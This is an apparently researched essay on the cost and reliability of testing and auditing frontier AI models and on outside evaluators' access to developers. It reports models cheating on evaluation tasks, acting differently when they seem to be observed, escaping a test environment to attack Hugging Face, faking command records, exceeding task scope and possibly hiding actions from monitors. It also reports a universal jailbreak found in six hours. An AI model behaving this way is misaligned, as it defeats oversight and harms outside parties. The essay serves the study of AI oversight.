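METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If METR added 20 tasks of 40 hours, 20 of 80 and 20 of 160, and had three people attempt each one, the work would take 16,800 hours and cost $840,000 at that rate, more than twice the $320,000 for running the HAL tests eight times. Even if METR had the money, Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a task lasting several weeks, since they would have to fit it around a job or quit.

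METR doesn't have to pay for human times again with every new model, as it does for agent runs. If it tested 30 models on the new tasks, the $840,000 would come to $28,000 per model. But the tasks are useful only until models can do nearly all of them. METR more than doubled its number of long tasks in January, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as already "nearly saturated". If the new tasks lasted for only five models, the cost would be $168,000 per model.

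Using estimated times saves the wages but makes the results less certain. Evaluators can also look for long tasks that are easy to grade. In MirrorCode, a benchmark on which METR published early results in April 2026, agents rebuild existing programs, one of them with 16,000 lines of code. An evaluator can presumably compare the new program's behaviour with the original's, which takes much less work than reading 16,000 lines. But many jobs that take people weeks have no original to compare with, and success at copying software may not carry over to them.

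### Affordable for whom?

Developers can easily afford the computing that evaluation requires. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk about reasoning models, the researcher Ben Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Even $5 million is 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. A developer can also run its own models without paying the retail price. Running the tests need not cause long delays, because HAL's software spreads runs over hundreds of machines and finishes in hours what could otherwise take weeks. Designing the tests and interpreting the results still take people's time.

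Outsiders face the same prices with much smaller budgets. The university centre that exposed Volkswagen had trouble covering $1.5 million a year, and $320,000 would be more than a fifth of that. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts each, costs more than $150,000. It argues that academic groups, journalists and even government institutes now run out of money before they reach a technical limit. HAL has many more results than in 2025, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports 29,923 runs and 54 models. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing, however, because testing them is so expensive.

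Many university groups could find $166 to $800 for a single pass through WebArena-Pro, so "out of reach" is too strong for some of this work. But they can't easily pay to test the most expensive models repeatedly on long tasks, soon after each release, which is also the kind of testing most likely to reveal a new danger. If only developers can afford it, outsiders have to trust the results that developers report.

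Evaluators would spend less on repeated runs if they shared detailed results. Hugging Face says a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same runs, then publish little more than a single score. The EvalEval Coalition's project Every Eval Ever offers a common format for detailed results. Ndzomga could study shorter tests only because HAL and another benchmark had published the outcome of every task. He recommends that all benchmark maintainers do this, in one simple file with a row for each agent and task, since they have already paid for the data.

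Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This looks optimistic for agent tests, because using every result twice would halve the cost, and Ndzomga's filter alone already saves slightly more than half. The claim is more plausible for tests like The Well, which nobody has found a general way to shorten. Sharing results doesn't help with a model that nobody has tested yet, and an outsider who reuses a developer's results is relying on the party being checked.

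Another way to save money is to wait. Cottier says that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If the trend continued, an outsider who couldn't afford $320,000 now could test models of the same ability in a year for about $36,000 at the slowest rate, or a few hundred dollars at the fastest. But by then, anyone who wanted to misuse models of that ability could also run them cheaply.

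## Have tests of AI models been cut short or defeated?

A frontier AI developer can pay for its own tests with a tiny share of its research budget, so pressure to shorten them is more likely to come from launch schedules. Every week of testing before a launch gives rivals another week to release something better. Developers publish little about how long they tested a model or what they left out, so some of the evidence comes from unnamed staff and some from lawyers suing the company. These sources deserve less weight than a developer's own documents.

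### From six months to a few days

The best-known claim dates from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days with o3, a newer, more capable model. Unnamed people involved in the work said the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

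Automation could explain much of the change. Cutting six months to, say, five days is a 36-fold reduction, and software that runs agent tests on hundreds of machines at once can save that much time. But tests that need people are harder to speed up. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which require custom data, outside experts and *fine-tuning* (extra training on a narrow subject that can bring out abilities the ordinary version doesn't show). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such testing only on older, weaker models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for instance, mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gave no results for newer models.

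If that is right, the omission is better evidence that testing was cut than the number of days is, because automation doesn't explain leaving a test out. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved during training, instead of the final models it released. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. That may be true, but test results for one version may not apply to a later one. Boeing, for example, changed MCAS after its engineers had done a sound analysis of an earlier version.

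Florida's attorney general has since made a similar claim about an earlier model, in a lawsuit the state filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 to beat a Google release by a day, and evaluated the model for one week instead of several months, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. No court has ruled on these claims. They are consistent with the Financial Times report, but the state's lawyers may have drawn on that report, so the suit adds little unless they have evidence of their own.

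### A pledge to stop

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped that promise in February 2026 when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's reasoning concerned what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while the others carried on. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

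This argument has some merit. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses, and if a less careful rival takes its place at the frontier, the public may gain nothing. But if two companies are level and each will pause only when it is six months ahead, neither will pause, even if each would prefer that both did.

Dropping the pledge makes a bad result less certain to have consequences, which lowers the value of testing, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic shortened any test. Anthropic can still choose to stop work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer.

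### Six hours to get past the safeguards

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, can complete a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI therefore relied on safeguards to make the public version refuse dangerous requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for many different requests.

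OpenAI said it fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. The institute, however, could not properly test the final version. This is documented, but the reason is less clear, since either a shortage of time or a technical problem could have prevented proper testing.

A proper retest takes much longer than six hours. Suppose OpenAI's fix made jailbreaks ten times harder to find, so that an expert needed 60 hours on average. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a second six-hour search would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. By the same reasoning as the sampling formula, testers would need about 180 hours without success to be 95% confident that the average is at least 60. That would cost $27,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. Three experts would need a week and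 a half, and a company with a launch date is more likely to object to the delay than to the cost.

Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepts that GPT-5.5 may be safe. OpenAI monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, which might stop someone who got past the model's refusals. But he objects that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe, and that the company was free to ignore the institute anyway.

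### Tests that finish without measuring much

METR ran into a different problem in June 2026, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the model, a set of tasks and enough computing power, but the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate depends on how those runs are treated.

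| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

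A simpler case shows how much the scoring of cheating matters. Suppose an agent attempts 20 long tasks, solves eight honestly, fails four and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the tasks it cheated on gives 67%, but from only 12 tasks, which may not be the most informative ones. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the agent, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the agent with skills it never showed. After METR discarded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

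METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This judgement is reasonable, but some of those scores came from OpenAI, the company being checked, and a past trend is weak evidence about whether a new model has departed from it.

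OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found the misbehaviour partly reassuring. It was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had itself noticed incidents and told METR about them, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaving, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. Better results could mean fewer faults or a weaker check, as with the PCAOB's low rate of deficient audits in 2025.

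A model may also behave differently for different people. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the person asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the average effects were small, but that people who seemed to work at AI companies got more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

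This is much milder than what Volkswagen did. The difference need not be deliberate, and a small average effect would barely change most test scores. The effect matters more for rare, dangerous behaviour, because a model could be slightly more cautious on average when tested and much more cautious in the few cases an evaluator cares about. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen.

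A test can measure the wrong thing even when there is no cheating or change in behaviour. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves over a longer conversation, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user gradually changes the context.

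### What this adds to the price

To look for cheating, someone has to read the agent's work, which takes longer than grading its answer. Fifteen minutes of review at $50 an hour adds $12.50 to a run, while the average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $1.84. If the reviewer finds a loophole in a task, someone has to repair the task and pay for the runs again.

Small differences in behaviour are expensive to detect. To compare how often a model does something under two conditions, an evaluator needs roughly

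*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

runs in each condition, where *p* is the average rate and *δ* is the difference between the two rates. This gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of runs for ordinary users and 8% for apparent evaluators. The evaluator needs about 3,300 runs of each kind, which would cost $12,000 at $1.84 a run and nearly $1 million at $150 a run. A difference half as large would take about four times as many runs.

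Conversations also cost more than single questions. If a user sends ten messages of equal length and the model rereads the whole conversation each time, it reads 55 times as much text as it would for a single question of that length, not counting its own replies.

A test of a dangerous model must also prevent it from doing harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring of every training run and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive the most urgent alerts must stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false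 alarm.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. That ratio is higher than in clinical trials, where site monitoring makes up 9 to 14% of the cost, and far higher than the cost of a benchmark relative to a training run. But the 20% is relative only to the computing used by the monitored models, which covers much less than OpenAI's whole research budget, and the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

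### The delays of 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed its own work several times after July, which is the best evidence that developers do not always put the schedule first.

| What OpenAI held up | What led to it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Running its best models in research with tools that could reach the internet, or with the ability to execute code | The Hugging Face attack | Some work resumed quickly, some was still waiting on 18 August |
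| Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | The attack, and early evidence about the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | Until 28 August |
| Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | Evidence of its hacking abilities | Released 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's unauthorised access to the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |
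| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | No end date announced |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, often on tasks that use tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August stoppage was partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The 27 days run from the announcement on 7 August to the release on 3 September, which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covers. They don't measure the delay to customers, because OpenAI had not published an earlier release date.

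OpenAI says that its security work has involved "great cost and delays", but it has given no figures. Its research computing cost about $5 billion in 2024, and two weeks of that, $192 million, gives a rough idea of the scale. The real cost could be lower, because only some of the work stopped and OpenAI could use the processors for something else. It could also be higher, because OpenAI's spending has probably grown since 2024 and a late product loses sales. Even a tenth of $192 million would be 60 times the $320,000 it would cost to run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests eight times, so delaying other work for testing can cost far more than running the tests.

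Most of the delays followed an incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Astra played no part in that attack. But the August pause came after agents had broken into another company's systems, so outsiders bore part of the burden of finding the fault. OpenAI also didn't find every problem during that pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August. About three weeks later, it had to stop its most capable models again.

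OpenAI used the September pause to run a more demanding check, in which it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of these flaws had let agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed them before restarting. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so people with no connection to OpenAI also benefited.

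GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test changing a decision without an accident first. The model did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and OpenAI held it back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the company's new requirements slow its releases. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers.

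Almost all of this rests on OpenAI's own account. Giving up a product launch is costly, which makes the account more believable, but outsiders still can't tell whether the repairs worked. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review inside OpenAI. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The AI Security Institute had been in much the same position with GPT-5.5 six months earlier. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators deeper access.

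### California's case

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knew some models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, because its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He says OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. He also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

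Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Four days earlier, non-profit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over similar incidents, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). That suit supports Pusateri's point about the industry, but it does not show whether OpenAI tested its own models safely.

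Bonta's central claim is that OpenAI ran risky tests without paying for enough protection around them, not that it tested too little. OpenAI conceded in its August post that monitoring had not covered every run that used tools, which supports part of this claim. Bonta also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards while experimenting with its models. This is less damaging than it sounds, because an evaluator who wants to know the worst a model can do may need a version that doesn't refuse. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol included a "railfree" version, presumably for this reason. But removing the safeguards is defensible only if the environment can contain the model without them.

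The figure of 80 losses of control is hard to interpret without the number of test runs. Eighty in 1,000 runs would be an alarming rate, while 80 in ten million could mean that OpenAI was looking carefully. The severity of the incidents also matters, as does whether OpenAI counted every attempt to break a rule or only the successful ones. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. His claim about the company's motives is even harder to prove, because haste and carelessness can leave the same gaps.

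### How to tell pressure from better methods

Suppose a developer used to spend 26 weeks on a test, with 5,000 agent runs and 2,000 hours of experts' time, and now spends three weeks. If it now does 20,000 runs and still uses 2,000 expert hours, it has become faster by running more machines and employing about 17 experts full time. If it does 20,000 runs with only 100 expert hours, the automated runs may or may not do the work the experts did. The test takes three weeks in both cases, so for readers to tell them apart, developers would have to publish the amount of work done, including any planned tests they skipped.

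The developer could then run the old and new tests on the same model, with ten known faults planted in it. If both tests find nine, the shorter one has probably lost little. If the new test finds only four, it is faster but less accurate, whatever the developer's reasons for the change. Planted faults can't represent dangers that nobody has thought of, so it would also be worth repeating the long test on an occasional release.

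The timing of shortened tests can provide evidence about why they were shortened. Automation should save time whatever competitors are doing, so it is a poor explanation if tests get shorter just before a rival's launch and longer again afterwards. Ibanez and Toffel used similar reasoning about food inspectors who were running late. One launch, such as GPT-4o's, could be a coincidence, and each company releases few major models, so the comparison would need several years of dates from several developers.

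Internal records would settle some cases more directly. An email in which a tester asks for two more weeks and a manager refuses because of the launch date would be strong evidence, especially if the tester named the work that would be left undone. The House committee could reconstruct what happened at Boeing because it had such records. Lawsuits may eventually produce similar records from AI developers, but only after the models are out of date.

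A fixed waiting period would at least give outsiders a reliable starting date. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a hash of each new checkpoint, a short fingerprint that identifies that exact version. Staff could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. The hash would also help show whether a company released the same version it tested, which was disputed in the case of OpenAI's checkpoints.

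The rule would make a developer wait the full ten days even if better methods had made the test faster, and the developer could do very little in that time. The developer would provide more information by also filing a list of planned tests at the start and the results at the end.

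## How many people, and how much access, does an outside audit of an AI developer need?

Lists of planned tests and results help outsiders only if somebody can check them against the company's own records. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, did some of this checking at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They spent six days there trying to establish what about 1,200 agents had done. Their evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

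If all three were there every day, they had 18 person-days. To read every message, each of them would have had to read about 3,900 a day, or one every nine seconds for ten hours. The team also had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, which record an agent's actions and reasoning during a run and were often many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or 36 years of full-time work. To finish in six ten-hour days, METR would have had to send almost 1,100 people.

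### What the researchers left to AI agents

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and checked what they could by hand. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so their summaries may be too charitable. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

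GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the researchers were relying on one of the models they were investigating. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI paid the researchers nothing but gave them free use of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. The cost of their time is less certain, but it can be roughly estimated from the budget of AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded to promote such audits. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff and their running costs for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, or $2,000 per working day. At that rate, the three researchers' time on site would have cost about $36,000, one-eleventh as much as the computing.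 The true figure is higher, since they must also have worked on the report between visits and afterwards. But an outside group that could pay three researchers might still be unable to afford the computing unless the developer donated it.

### What they could not check

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already proposed in public. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs would be effective, how training had produced the agents' behaviour, or whether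 that behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which the outside researchers could not test. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The outside researchers could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

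To test whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. This is a clever check because it compares two sets of records that OpenAI had collected in different ways. But it can't reveal anything missing from both, and by the sampling formula even a perfect result on 100 messages would be compatible with a gap of up to 3%. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of commands. All the fakes that the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find.

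More time improved the result a good deal. OpenAI originally agreed to a two-day visit, and the researchers started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited them back for two more visits of two days each, and on the last one it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. Until then, they had thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of an agent's name. If the audit had ended after the first visit, it would have contained that mistake and perhaps others, and the researchers had no right to insist on coming back.

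OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private version, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state that they identified any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

### What the assurance levels ask for

The investigation covered one incident, and an audit of the whole company would need to cover much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. For each, they would look at the company's software, hardware and management. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit should give.

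| Level | How far auditors go | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on the company's information and report mainly on a particular system | The best of current practice, proposed as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
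| AAL-4 | Rule out deception on any important matter | Not yet feasible |

The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit neatly into this table. The researchers read the unedited reasoning of an unreleased model, which is deeper access than most outsiders get, and they tested OpenAI's data instead of taking it on trust. But AAL-2 requires looking at the company as a whole, which they could not do.

Auditors cannot reach the top two levels just by adding staff, because they still lack a reliable way to tell whether a company's own list of its models and training runs is complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that philanthropists, governments and developers fund research on the missing methods, and that the leading companies take part in early trials.

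The levels also don't cover how long a conclusion will remain true. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, review the company again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring in between. This makes auditing continuous work, so a headcount is of little use without the period it covers.

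### Moving in

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked with limited access to developers' models and internal information. Early that year, several developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could publish.

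An *embedded evaluator* goes further and works inside the developer, with access to internal models, records and staff. METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test how well the company monitored its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the devices the researchers used never left the building. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. If both worked every weekday, they spent 32 person-days there. That was enough to find the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, and they wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI.

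In September, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman then made the same pledge for OpenAI, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR started work at Anthropic in October, reportedly with six people. A later report, published with some passages redacted, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report prompted concern about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

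OpenAI announced its own pilots with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look at whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will send six people for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation after training. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, separately, to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works), will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

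| Arrangement | People | Time | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation (METR and Redwood) | 3 | 6 days | Transcripts and messages from OpenAI; nine of its researchers | None, but about $400,000 of free computing | Full report; OpenAI could redact |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring (METR and Redwood) | 2 | 3 weeks | Internal code, documentation and some staff | – | Broad summary; no right to disclose redactions |
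| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | – | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | 6 weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Own report with redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | – | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | None, under METR's general policy | – |
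| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | Inner workings of models in training | – | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If a model has tried to disable its monitoring, six people may well find the evidence in a few weeks. OpenAI's claim that no model has tried this is much harder to confirm, as claims of absence usually are.

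### "Employee-like access"

Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access", and critics say that OpenAI has not delivered it. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it hopes for a broader arrangement in early 2027.

Much of the criticism concerns evaluators' conversations with employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to freely. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee who knows about a hidden problem can't easily tell Apollo in confidence. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise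 State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the evaluators investigate and gives each organisation different terms. It adds that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed in October, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack and later lost his job there, thinks the company is quietly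 withdrawing Altman's promise.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the evaluators will have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Secrecy is also a real problem for the company. CNA reports that AI companies worry that evaluators could take confidential information to rivals.

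Narrow assignments are reasonable for small teams, because six people with access to the whole company might spend four months learning where everything is. The critics have a stronger case about who chooses the assignment. METR will at least set its own priorities within the training run it studies, but OpenAI chose the run. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. That promise is hard to test, because an evaluator who hasn't seen a document can't tell why the company withheld it.

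Transluce's partial answer is to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so that each refusal has a downside for OpenAI. Disagreements can also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's complete findings. The weakest of Transluce's terms is probably the ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce had tested it beforehand under these terms and found it dangerous, it could have told the committee but not Hugging Face or anyone else.

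Mowshowitz thinks the pilots fall short of what Altman pledged, but he welcomes them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them and he thinks the organisations are well chosen. He makes an exception for Goodfire's assignment, which looks to him more like contract work for OpenAI than an assessment of it.

### Bank examiners

People who want permanent evaluators inside AI companies often compare these evaluators to the government examiners who work full time inside the largest banks. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal regulator, worked inside JPMorgan Chase.

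| Check | People | Person-days | Staff cost at $2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | 3 | 18 | $36,000 |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | Up to 32 | $64,000 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | About 520 | About $1 million |
| Examiners at JPMorgan Chase, one year | 110 | About 25,000 | About $51 million |

The last column applies AVERI's costs to every check, so it compares the size of the checks rather than what anyone was paid. The team examining the bank was nearly 50 times as large as Apollo's, measured in person-days. But the bank had about 260,000 employees, so there was one examiner for every 2,400. At that ratio, an AI developer with 5,000 employees would have two. Neither comparison shows how many evaluators a developer needs, because the amount to check depends more on how many models it runs and what they can do than on how many people it employs.

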